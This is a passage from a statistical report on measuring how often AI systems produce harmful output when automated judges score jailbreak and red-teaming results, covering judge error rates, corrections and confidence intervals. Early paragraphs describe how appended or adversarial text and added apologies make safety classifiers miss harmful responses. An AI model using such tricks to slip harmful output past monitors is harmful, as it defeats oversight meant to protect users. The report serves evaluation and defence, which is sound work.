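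A response's length can also affect a judge's accuracy. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text after the harmful part of a response, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose with the length of the addition, from 0.12 to 0.94. The added text read like a refusal, so length was not the only thing that changed. Text added to mislead a judge can cause even more misses, and in one such test WildGuard missed every harmful response.

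Apologies are likely to mislead judges because safe answers so often begin with one. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 requests. The judge had to say which response was safer or call a tie. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one had an apology added at the front, so the right answer was always a tie. Scores could range from −100 (the judge always prefers the original) to 100 (it always prefers the version with the apology). Nine of the eleven judges scored 39 or more, including GPT-4 Turbo at 97, while Command R scored −49.

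The effect was smaller when the two responses came from different models, which is how people normally use such judges. Adding an apology to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the two responses changed it by up to 29 points. Lengthening a response without changing its meaning changed win rates by no more than 2 points. All the judges date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may be less affected by such changes.

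A judge's agreement with people did not predict how much apologies would affect its judgments. Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement with the human majority, at 62%, but apologies hardly changed its judgments, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed more often, at 67%. If nearly all the safe responses in a calibration set (items with both a human label and a judge label) open with "I'm sorry", a judge that only looks for those words will score very well on it. The team can check for this by comparing the judge's accuracy on responses with and without an apology.

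### Splitting the calibration set

The general method is to divide the calibration set into groups and calculate s and f in each. Useful groupings include the system that wrote the output, the topic, the length, the language, and the form of the answer, such as a refusal, a list or a story. The team should choose the groups before looking at the results, because if it tries enough groupings, some group will look bad by chance. Running the judge twice on the same items shows how much its results vary between runs, and differences smaller than that aren't worth explaining. In the study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices on an identical rerun, even with its randomness setting at zero.

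Each group needs enough harmful items of its own. About 60 per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an s of 0.9 and an s of 0.7 at the 5% significance level. Random sampling would rarely supply that many for every group, so the sampling designs described earlier matter even more here.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full example. Its judge combines three automated scores to decide whether an attack got dangerous help from a model. Five red team members labelled 600 responses, and the judge agreed with the final labels on 89% of them. The breakdown by topic follows, with 95% Wilson intervals for the miss rate.

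| Topic | Harmful items | Missed | Miss rate (1 − s) | False flags / harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 60 | 20 | 33% (23–46%) | 0 / 20 |
| Explosives | 52 | 14 | 27% (17–40%) | 1 / 85 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 48 | 11 | 23% (13–37%) | 2 / 91 |
| Chemical | 42 | 8 | 19% (10–33%) | 5 / 66 |
| Cyber | 44 | 5 | 11% (5–24%) | 0 / 92 |

The judge's miss rate differs threefold between biology and cyber, but a chi-squared test across all five topics gives a p-value of about 0.11. The 246 harmful items therefore don't establish that the miss rate varies by topic. The sensible response is to collect more labels for biology rather than conclude that the miss rate is the same for every topic.

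In the first round of labels, the judge appeared to miss all five harmful responses from GPT-5.5. When reviewers relabelled every disagreement without seeing the earlier verdicts, they found all five harmless. Harmful responses were so rare that a few human labelling mistakes had accounted for the whole "harmful" group. The review raised overall agreement from 86% to 89%, though part of that gain comes from rechecking only the disagreements.

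The judge's miss rates for the two weaker models are close, 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% for Grok 4.3, and Timm and colleagues conclude that judge errors do not affect their comparisons. They could not measure s for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 because none of the 200 audited responses was harmful. However, finding 0 harmful responses out of 100 for each model puts its harm rate below about 3% among responses like those sampled.

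The pooled miss rate of 24% probably understates how much harm the judge misses in normal use. For Gemini and Grok, the researchers chose about equal numbers of responses that the judge had flagged and passed, and calculated the rates without weights. Of the 194 flagged responses, 188 were harmful, as were 58 of the 206 passed responses. If the judge flags only 20% of attack attempts in normal use, at these rates it would catch about 46% of the harmful responses rather than 76%.

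A calibration set can also lack outputs from the system that matters most, the one a developer is about to release. The developer can simulate this with systems whose outputs people have already labelled, by estimating s and f without the newest system and then checking how far off the estimates are for it. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) takes this approach to classifiers. It fixes each cutoff on validation data, then tests on two benchmarks absent from training, with responses from models released after the researchers had assembled the training data.

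### Close to a coin flip

The most alarming result on changed conditions comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, whose headline claim is that harm judges do little better than chance on answers from attacked models. The researchers sent 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B), some directly and some with one of four attack methods. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and people labelled only answers that scored above 0.5.

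This produced 6,642 labels (the paper gives 6,442 in one place), with at least 105 for every pairing of model and method. People found 1,437 answers harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives these shares as 78% and 22%, which must be the wrong way round, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The error matters because the harmful share is StrongREJECT's precision on the labelled answers. Nearly four in five of its flags were false, even though the human rule counted partial compliance as harmful.

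The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for every pairing. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. On a balanced set, these accuracies correspond to a J of −0.10 and 0.16. Moving the cutoff would not have made the judges reliable. JailJudge, another safety model, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's answers, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

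These accuracies are for answers that one judge had already flagged, which are much harder to classify than answers in general. On System A, a second judge with the same error rates as the first would also catch 160 harmful responses and wrongly flag 294 harmless ones. If the two judges react to similar cues, they might share 140 of the catches and 200 of the false flags. The second judge would be right on 96.7% of all 10,000 responses. Among the 454 responses the first judge flagged, it would flag 88% of the harmful ones and 68% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy on a subset with equal numbers of each would be 60%. Its accuracy is lower there because the first judge has removed nearly all the easy harmless responses, leaving those that look harmful to a judge.

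The paper's result is therefore narrower than its headline. The near-chance accuracy on flagged answers is useful to teams that pass flagged answers to another judge, but the result gives no estimate of s or f for any of the judges over everything a model writes. The researchers left out unflagged answers because almost all were refusals or irrelevant text, and labelling them would have used up the budget. That is understandable, but it leaves the amount of harm StrongREJECT missed unknown.

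The same classifier got very different results in its developers' tests. *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that it outperformed all existing classifiers on a hand-labelled validation set. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, reran it on that set's 596 items and found 90% accuracy. The table compares the classifier's results, with s, f and J calculated from the published figures.

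| Outputs | s | f | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' validation set (Gao) | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 100 balanced responses (Eiras and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| The same responses as stories | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Two Llama models under one attack (Wan and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.006 | 0.56 |
| Flagged answers from Gemma 27B (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) | – | – | 0.16 |
| Flagged answers from Llama 3.1 8B (same study) | – | – | −0.10 |

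Selection surely accounts for much of the gap between the top row and the bottom two, because most test sets contain many answers that any judge gets right. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The HarmBench classifier was right on 97.4% of all the responses, but on only about four in five of the 112 where the judges disagreed. The same classifier can therefore have high agreement on its developer's test set and near-chance accuracy on flagged answers. Newer models and different attacks may also account for some of the gap. Different ideas of harm probably don't, because *HarmBench* counts any clear attempt as a success, a compliance rule like the one in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

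*A Coin Flip for Safety* also uses precision to correct published attack success rates, multiplying each rate by the judge's precision. This removes false flags but does nothing about missed harm, since:

q × precision = θ × s

For System A, multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision gives 4.54% × 0.35 = 1.6%, against a true rate of 2%. The product is a lower limit on harm, and it can be far too low if s is small. The precision must be measured on the outputs being corrected. Gao recommends the same multiplication, but with the classifier's precision of 0.835 on the validation set, where about 45% of items are harmful. If the classifier kept the same s and f on answers with a true harm rate of 5%, it would flag 20% of them, and the corrected rate would be 17%. The next section describes a correction that uses both error rates.

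StrongREJECT's precision varies widely between studies. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 answers it had flagged and found a precision of 59% on single answers, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* found 22%. The two studies share some models and attacks but differ in their labelling rules and mix of answers.

### When one flag out of many answers counts as success

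When an evaluation counts a request as a success if the judge flags any of several answers, false flags accumulate in the same way as real harm. If a system never produces harm, and the judge wrongly flags each answer independently with probability f, the chance of at least one flag in N answers is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

With f = 1% and N = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so an evaluator would report a 63% attack success rate for a perfectly safe system.

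| f | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (System A's judge) | 3% | 26% | 95% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the false success rate under 5% with 100 answers, f would have to be about 0.05%. None of the judges in this report's tables has an f near that on red-teaming outputs.

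The formula assumes that every request is equally likely to draw a false flag. In practice the judge will wrongly flag answers to some requests again and again, perhaps because every refusal contains the word "bomb". Suppose f is 20% for one request in twenty and zero for the rest, which still averages 1%. After 100 answers per request, the judge will have flagged nearly all of that one-twentieth, for a false success rate of about 5%. With an average f of 1% and 100 answers, 63% is the worst case if the answers to each request are independent. A team can measure its own false success rate by running a set of harmless requests through the same procedure, with the same N, and counting how many come out as successes.

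Requiring more than one flag reduces false alarms. With a false-flag rate of f = 1% and 100 answers, the chance of two or more false flags is 26%, and of four or more it is 2%. But if four flags are required, a system that really does give one harmful answer in a hundred would usually pass as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request, and illustrates the reason with an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate by the judge's count and the lowest after correcting for the judge's precision.

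*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* reaches the more reassuring conclusion that repeated sampling is often less vulnerable to false flags, because most successful requests had several flagged answers. Even when the judge flagged just one of many answers, precision was 54%, hardly worse than the 59% for single answers. This reasoning assumes that false flags on the same request are independent. If something about the request itself causes the false flags, ten flags are little better evidence than one. The paper's corrected table lowers single-answer rates by only about a fifth, although a precision of 59% would lower them by two-fifths.

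Repeated sampling does uncover real harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests and found by hand that about 42% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful answer. Automated evaluators gave sharply different rates for the same answers. The hand count was one person's judgment without a written rule, but it suggests the best remedy, which is to have a person check the answers a judge flags. On these 5,000 answers, a judge with f = 1% would produce about 50 false flags, and a person could check the flagged answers in an afternoon, stopping at the first truly harmful one for each request.

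### Judges that make the same mistakes

If judges made mistakes independently, a team could replace much of the human labelling with a vote among several judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this by measuring each judge's accuracy on the answers that all the other judges got wrong. If errors were independent, that accuracy would be the same as the judge's overall accuracy. For three of the four judges, it fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on those answers. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels.

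The researchers also offer a benchmark of the 41 requests that judges score most accurately, which raises average accuracy from 57% to 70%. This makes measurements somewhat cleaner, but it leaves out the requests on which judges are weakest, and 70% accuracy on balanced data is still a J of only 0.40.

Work on general-purpose judges puts a number on the overlap. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

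effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Neither study is about harm, but the same mechanism applies to harm judges because developers train these models in similar ways.

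A panel works better when its judges have opposite biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three that included one judge favouring the first response in a pair and one favouring the second. Its verdicts were more stable than those of most single judges, though apologies and response order still affected them.

A second judge seems to help most where the first is unsure. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports on 200 responses labelled by people and several judges. Among the uncertain cases that the first judge would pass to another, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful responses but also flagged 26% of the harmless ones. The first judge had confidently labelled ten other harmful responses as harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one of those ten, the same one, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini caught none.

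With ten items, the true catch rate could be from about 2% to 40%. Some of the ten may also be human labeling errors rather than missed harm, because the final label followed one designated annotator when the two annotators disagreed. When two of the strongest models both label a response harmless and a person labels it harmful, someone should read it again without seeing any of the earlier verdicts.

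## Correcting a measured harm rate for the judge's known errors

A team that has measured s and f on suitable outputs can use them to remove the bias from the flagged rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for epidemiologists, who face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

### From the flagged rate back to the harm rate

The first section's formula for the flagged rate has a second form:

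q = θs + (1 − θ)f = f + θ(s − f)

Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (q − f) / (s − f)

Subtracting f removes the flags that the judge would raise if nothing were harmful. Dividing by s − f (Youden's J) scales up the remainder to make up for missed harm. For System A, the estimate is (0.0454 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 2.0%, which is the true rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when s equals f, because the denominator is then zero.

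The same algebra gives the bias in an uncorrected rate:

q − θ = f − (1 − s + f)θ

The bias crosses zero at θ = f / (1 − s + f), which for System A's judge is the 13% from the first section. Dividing the bias by θ gives the relative bias, f/θ − (1 − s + f). Poor recall can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but f/θ has no upper limit, so false flags cause most of the error when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues give an example with a harm rate of 0.1%, a recall of 0.90 and an f of 0.1%. About half of all flags are then false, and the measured rate is 90% too high.

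The next table shows the flagged rate for System A's judge and for two improved versions of it.

| True harm rate (θ) | s = 0.80, f = 0.03 | Better recall: s = 0.90, f = 0.03 | Fewer false flags: s = 0.80, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| 13% | 13.0% | 14.3% | 11.3% |
| 30% | 26.1% | 29.1% | 24.7% |

At a harm rate of 2%, better recall makes the uncorrected rate slightly worse, because there are fewer misses to offset the false flags.

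The size of the correction therefore depends on how far the harm rate is from the crossing point, and a small correction doesn't mean the judge is good. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 add-on packages for AI agents and flagged 26.1% of them as having a security vulnerability. In a sample of 200 that people had labelled, the scanner caught 52 of 63 vulnerable packages and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 safe ones. The correction moved the estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5%. The scanner's J is 0.77, the same as for System A's judge, where the correction cuts the rate by more than half. The scanner's correction is small because its crossing point is 25%, very close to the rate it measured.

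*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports raw and corrected rates side by side. A GPT-5.4 judge decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity s of 87.1% and a false-positive rate f of 3.2%. The correction changed rates near 20% by less than a point, as expected, since with these error rates it leaves a raw rate of about 20% unchanged. The largest changes were to raw rates of 5% to 8%. By the formula, a raw rate of 5% becomes 2.1% and one of 8% becomes 5.7%.

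### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A team has only estimates of s and f from a calibration set, and an error in either one carries through to the corrected rate. For System A, one percentage point of error in f moves the estimate by (1 − θ)/J, or 1.27 points, while one point of error in s moves it by θ/J, or 0.026 points. If the team estimated f at 2% instead of 3%, it would report a harm rate of 3.3%. If it estimated s at 0.70 instead of 0.80, it would report 2.3%.

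The variance of the corrected rate adds up these effects. Let n be the number of outputs that the judge scored, m0 the number of harmless calibration items and m1 the number of harmful ones. Then:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m0 + θ² s(1 − s)/m1] / J²

Suppose System A's team has 300 harmless and 100 harmful calibration items.

| Quantity | Items | Its standard error | Effect of a one-point error on the estimate | Error passed on |
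|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate (q) | 10,000 | 0.21 points | 1.30 points | 0.27 points |
| False positive rate (f) | 300 | 0.98 points | 1.27 points | 1.25 points |
| Sensitivity (s) | 100 | 4.0 points | 0.026 points | 0.10 points |

Squaring the entries in the last column, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.3 points on an estimate of 2%. About 95% of the variance comes from uncertainty in f, although the team measured f on three times as many items as s. Having the judge score more outputs would barely reduce the standard error, which would still be 1.26 points with an unlimited number.

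The variance also grows with 1/J². That factor is 1.7 for System A's judge, 4 for a judge with a J of 0.5, and more than 100 for a judge of biology answers whose J Fiedler estimated at 0.09. The corrected intervals for the biology judge covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

**Dividing the labels.** The best ratio of m0 to m1 follows from the variance formula:

m0/m1 = ((1 − θ)/θ) × √(f(1 − f) / (s(1 − s)))

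For System A, the exact ratio is about 21 harmless items for each harmful one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose a simpler rule that a team can apply after a pilot of about ten items of each kind. Their rule assumes a nearly perfect judge and uses q where the exact formula has θ. It gives a ratio of about 8 to 1, because System A's q is more than twice its θ. This approximation barely increases the standard error. With 400 labels, the standard error is 1.56 points for an equal split, 1.19 for the simpler rule and 1.17 for the exact ratio. Reducing it to half a point would take about 2,800 harmless items, so no split of 400 labels comes close.

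Human labels alone can give a more precise harm rate than a corrected judge. If people read 400 random responses from System A and counted the harmful ones, the standard error would be 0.7 points. That is smaller than for any of the corrected estimates above, which use the same number of human labels plus 10,000 judge labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rate has a smaller variance than the rate from human labels alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited judge labels. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, it does only if between 17% and 83% of the outputs are harmful. At System A's harm rate and sensitivity, f would have to be below about 0.9%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the correction to have the smaller variance, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

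The correction is still useful because a team can apply the same s and f to next week's outputs without the new human labels that counting by hand would require, provided the error rates have not changed. But when the calibration items are a random sample of the outputs, the Rogan–Gladen estimator ignores how many of them were harmful. Prediction-powered inference, which the next section explains, uses that count. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

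### Intervals

Treating s and f as exact and counting only the sampling error in q makes the interval for System A about five times too narrow (first row below). *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* lists several published intervals calculated this way.

| Method | 95% interval for System A (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|
| Treating s and f as exact | 1.5% to 2.5% |
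| Delta method | −0.5% to 4.5% |
| Adjusted (Lang and Reiczigel) | 0% to 4.2% |
| Bootstrap | about −0.8% to 4.3% |

**The delta method** derives the variance formula by approximating the estimator with a straight line near the estimate. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval is easy to calculate but assumes a symmetric, bell-shaped error distribution, which fits poorly when the calibration set has only nine false flags.

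Published intervals for corrected harm rates are worth recalculating. Liu and colleagues report a corrected rate of 26.5% with an interval of 23.1% to 30.2%, and say that they used the delta method. Applying the variance formula to their counts gives a wider interval of about 21.5% to 31.5%.

**The adjusted interval**, which Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014, first adds one flagged and one unflagged imaginary item to the harmless calibration items, the same to the harmful ones, and about two of each to the scored outputs. It then recalculates the estimate and its standard error, shifts the centre slightly and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues tested it on a simulated judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, using 1,000 scored items and 200 calibration items, with 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates. The interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate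 tested. An interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates near the crossing point.

The bootstrap here resamples the scored outputs and the calibration items separately and recalculates the corrected rate each time. It is useful when the estimate has several stages. Rafe and Das corrected their count of crash reports for both the model's errors and the keyword screen's misses, then bootstrapped the whole calculation, which gave an interval of 5,306 to 5,577 crashes around the estimate of 5,467.

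Both the delta method and the bootstrap give intervals that are too narrow when the calibration set contains no false flags. Suppose a judge flags 0.5% of 10,000 outputs and none of 300 harmless calibration items, with s still at 0.80. The estimates of f and its variance are both zero, so the delta method gives an interval of 0.4% to 0.8%. The bootstrap also treats f as exactly zero, because every resample contains only unflagged items. But by the rule of three, f could be as high as 1%, more than enough to produce every flag. The adjusted interval allows for this by adding imaginary items, and runs from 0% to 1.1%.

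### What a negative estimate means

A harm rate can't be negative, but the corrected rate is negative whenever q, the share of outputs the judge flags, is smaller than f, its estimated false positive rate.

Chance is one explanation for a negative estimate. System A's estimate turns negative if the judge wrongly flags 14 or more of the 300 harmless items in the calibration set, instead of the expected 9. This would happen to about 7% of teams with calibration sets of this size. If chance is the cause, a team can sensibly conclude that the harm rate is too low for this calibration set to distinguish from zero, and the upper end of the interval is the useful number.

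The other explanation is that f is higher on the calibration items than on the outputs. For example, if the team corrected the rate for ordinary traffic with the f of about 13% from System A's red-teaming test, it would get (0.0454 − 0.13) / 0.67, or about −13%. Sampling error cannot explain a figure so far below zero, so the team needs a new calibration set.

Most teams publish a negative estimate as zero, which is reasonable for a single figure, but they should keep the original value in their records. If a team measures harm every week and replaces each negative estimate with zero before averaging, the average will be too high, because the replacement reduces chance errors on the low side but not those on the high side.

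### When the error rates do not carry over

The correction assumes that the judge has the same s and f on the calibration items as on the outputs it scores. The share of harmful items can differ, so a team can calibrate on a set that is 25% harmful and correct a rate of 2%. Lee and colleagues show this in simulations that hold the true rate of the scored items at 50% and vary the calibration set's rate from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased, while four alternatives, including prediction-powered inference, are biased whenever the two rates differ.

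The simulated judge has the same chance of error on every item with the same true label. A real judge's chance of error varies among such items, as the previous section showed with stories, refusals and apologies. The harmful calibration items therefore have to be a fair sample of the system's harmful outputs, and the harmless ones a fair sample of its harmless outputs.

**Weights.** The way a team picks calibration items can bias the estimates of s and f even if all the items come from the right system. Suppose System A's team labels 200 random flagged responses and 200 random unflagged ones, and finds about 70 harmful responses in the first group and one in the second. Without weights, the team would estimate s at 99% and f at 39%, which gives a corrected harm rate of −59%. With sampling weights of 2.3 for each flagged response and 48 for each unflagged one, the estimates of s and f centre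 on 80% and 3% again.

The same problem, in a much milder form, affects the figures for agent add-ons. Liu and colleagues oversampled flagged packages, so 30% of their 200 labelled packages were flagged, compared with 26.1% of the whole collection. They weighted the labelled packages by whether people had found them vulnerable, which cannot correct s because every vulnerable package gets the same weight whether or not the scanner caught it. Weighting by the scanner's verdict instead lowers s from 0.83 to 0.80 and f from 0.058 to 0.049, and raises the corrected rate from 26.5% to 28.4%.

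**Errors that depend on the item.** If the harm rate is a share of views, as at Pinterest, s and f have to be shares of views too. Suppose a tenth of harmless posts get 60% of the harmless views, and the judge wrongly flags 6% of those posts and 2% of the rest. Then f is 2.4% of harmless posts but 4.4% of harmless views. If the true harm rate is 2% of views and s is 0.80, the judge would flag 5.9% of views. Correcting that figure with the f for posts would give 4.5%, more than twice the true rate.

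The correction reproduces the rate the human labellers would have found, including their mistakes. If the single reader described earlier labelled System A's calibration set, the corrected rate would be that reader's 3.8%, not 2%.

### When to leave the rate uncorrected

The correction removes bias but adds noise, sometimes enough to make the estimate worse. Fiedler credits Matthias Greiner with showing in 2003 that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. System A's raw rate is off by 2.5 points, and the corrected rate would typically be off by more than that if the team had fewer than about 75 harmless calibration items. Near the crossing point, the raw rate has almost no bias, so the correction only adds noise.

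Pinterest publishes the uncorrected rate internally by default. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. Part of the reason is cost, since measuring a small f takes many human-labeled harmless posts. System A's rate clearly needs correcting under this rule, because its f is two-thirds of its q.

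The first half of the rule depends only on false flags. If f were zero and s were 0.5, it would never trigger the correction, although the measured rate would be half the true rate. This matters less for Pinterest than for a published safety claim, because the company mostly wants to know whether harm is rising or falling, and a constant s leaves percentage changes intact. A sudden rise in the measured rate is more likely to mislead, since nearly all posts are harmless and even a small increase in f adds many false flags. When an alert fires, the team has the model label the same posts again and sends the positives with the most influence on the estimate to experts. If the experts find that model errors caused the alert, the team measures s and f again, applies the correction and recalculates the affected days.

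The formula cannot correct a harm rate when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. The gate's measured s (0 out of 23) and its q (0 out of 100) are therefore both zero.

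A reported rate of 0% can put an upper limit on the true rate if the judge's sensitivity, s, is known and above zero. If a judge flags none of 100 conversations, then by the rule of three its flag rate, q, is probably below 3%. With a known s of 0.80, the true rate would probably be below about 3.8%. The paper concludes that a reported 0% cannot put any limit on the true rate, which is right for the coffee gate. Its s could be anything from zero to about 13%, and at zero there is no limit.

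This happened because the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed check. A language model also judged the conversations and wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220, but nobody had connected those notes to the gate. A team in this position can count the notes as flags and measure s and f for them.

The paper also gives a hypothetical example in which the gate reports a 10% defect rate. With s around 0.2, the corrected rate would be between 29% and 56%. The estimator needs q, s and f to count the same thing, but the paper acknowledges that its s is the share of recurring defect patterns that the gate caught, while the 10% is a share of conversations. It also acknowledges that it assumed f rather than measuring it.

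### Rare harms in real conversations

The correction matters most, and is hardest to make, for published rates of rare behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI describes these as initial estimates that may change materially. In a footnote, it says that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives, and compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The post does not give s, f or precision for the detector, or say whether the rates are corrected.

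If they are raw flagged rates, each one sets an upper limit on f, as the harassment rate in OpenAI's system card did. The table also shows the values of f at which about half the flags would be false and at which Pinterest would start correcting. The last column is the number of harmless messages that people would have to check, without finding a false flag, to show that f is below Pinterest's threshold.

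| Published share of messages | Highest possible f | Half of flags false | Pinterest's threshold | Harmless messages to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (psychosis or mania) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.03% (emotional attachment) | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 33,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.05% (suicidal thoughts or intent) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |

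A detector with an f of 0.1% would be excellent by the standards of the judges tested on red-teaming outputs, but it would flag ten times the published share of messages for psychosis or mania even if no user were ill. OpenAI's detector must therefore have a far lower f on ordinary messages, which is plausible because most of them are about things like homework, code or recipes and look nothing like a crisis. But the published 0.01% is compatible with an f of 1 in 20,000, which would make about half of the flags false, and with an f of 1 in 100,000, which would make about a tenth of them false.

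Checking 300,000 harmless messages is not the only way to settle this. People can read a sample of the flagged messages and measure precision directly. Solving the previous section's formula for θ gives:

θ = q × precision / s

For System A, reading 200 of the flagged responses and measuring s on 100 harmful ones would give a standard error of about 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 points for the 400-item calibration set. The error is smaller because the 200 flagged responses contain about 130 false flags, while the 300 harmless calibration items contain only nine. But the team has to measure precision again for each new set of outputs, whereas s and f may carry over.

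By labeling a few hundred flagged messages from each detector, OpenAI could estimate its precision to within a few points. That would leave s, the share of real cases the detector flags, as the remaining unknown, and the estimated true rate is inversely proportional to s. If half of the flags for psychosis or mania are correct, the true rate is 0.006% of messages when s is 0.8 and 0.025% when s is 0.2.

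## Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction starts from the judge's flagged rate and removes its bias. A team can also start from human labels on a random sample of the outputs, which already give an unbiased estimate of θ, and use the judge only to reduce the noise.

### From the human mean to PPI++

Suppose people label 300 random responses from System A. The share they call harmful estimates θ with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 300), or 0.81 percentage points. The judge has labelled all 10,000 responses, so the team can check whether the sample is typical. If the judge flags 6% of the sample but only 4.54% of all responses, the sample probably contains a larger share of harmful responses than the full set, and the team should lower its estimate.

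Prediction-powered inference (PPI), from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), applies the whole difference:

PPI estimate = human mean + (judge's mean on all outputs − judge's mean on the labelled outputs)

Say that people find 7 harmful responses among the 300, and the judge flags 18, including 5 of the 7. The human mean is 2.33%, and PPI moves it to 2.33 + 4.54 − 6.00, or 0.87%. That is much too far, because 13 of the 18 flags were false and an excess of false flags says nothing about harm. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the difference by a weight λ:

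PPI++ estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on all outputs − judge's mean on the labelled outputs)

With λ = 0 the judge labels have no effect on the estimate, and with λ = 1 the formula is plain PPI. With λ = 0.35 the estimate is 1.8%, close to the true 2%.

The estimate is unbiased even if the judge flags at random or flags only harmless texts, provided that nobody used the labelled items to build the judge. The labelled responses are a random sample, so the judge's mean on them differs from its mean on all outputs only by chance, and the difference averages zero over repeated samples. A bad judge can still make the estimate noisier. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at its disagreements with the human labels makes the method underestimate its errors.

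The noise depends on λ. With λ = 1 (plain PPI), it comes from the responses on which the judge and humans disagree. The judge is wrong on 3.3% of System A's responses, while only 2% are harmful, so plain PPI is noisier than using human labels alone. Chen and colleagues show that when both labels are yes or no, the best λ is the judge's precision (the harmful share of flagged responses) minus the harmful share of unflagged responses, or slightly less if there are few judge labels. For System A that is 0.352 − 0.004, or about 0.35. When harm is rare, the best λ is close to the judge's precision, and plain PPI beats human labels alone only if that precision is above about 50%.

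The table compares four estimates from the same 300 random labels. It treats the judge's rate on all 10,000 outputs as exact, which changes the standard errors by less than 0.03 points.

| Estimate | Standard error | Random human labels giving the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.34 points | 110 |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 1.04 points | 180 |
| Human labels alone | 0.81 points | 300 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.35) | 0.69 points | 410 |

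A judge that is right on 97% of items is thus worth about 110 extra labels. The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones:

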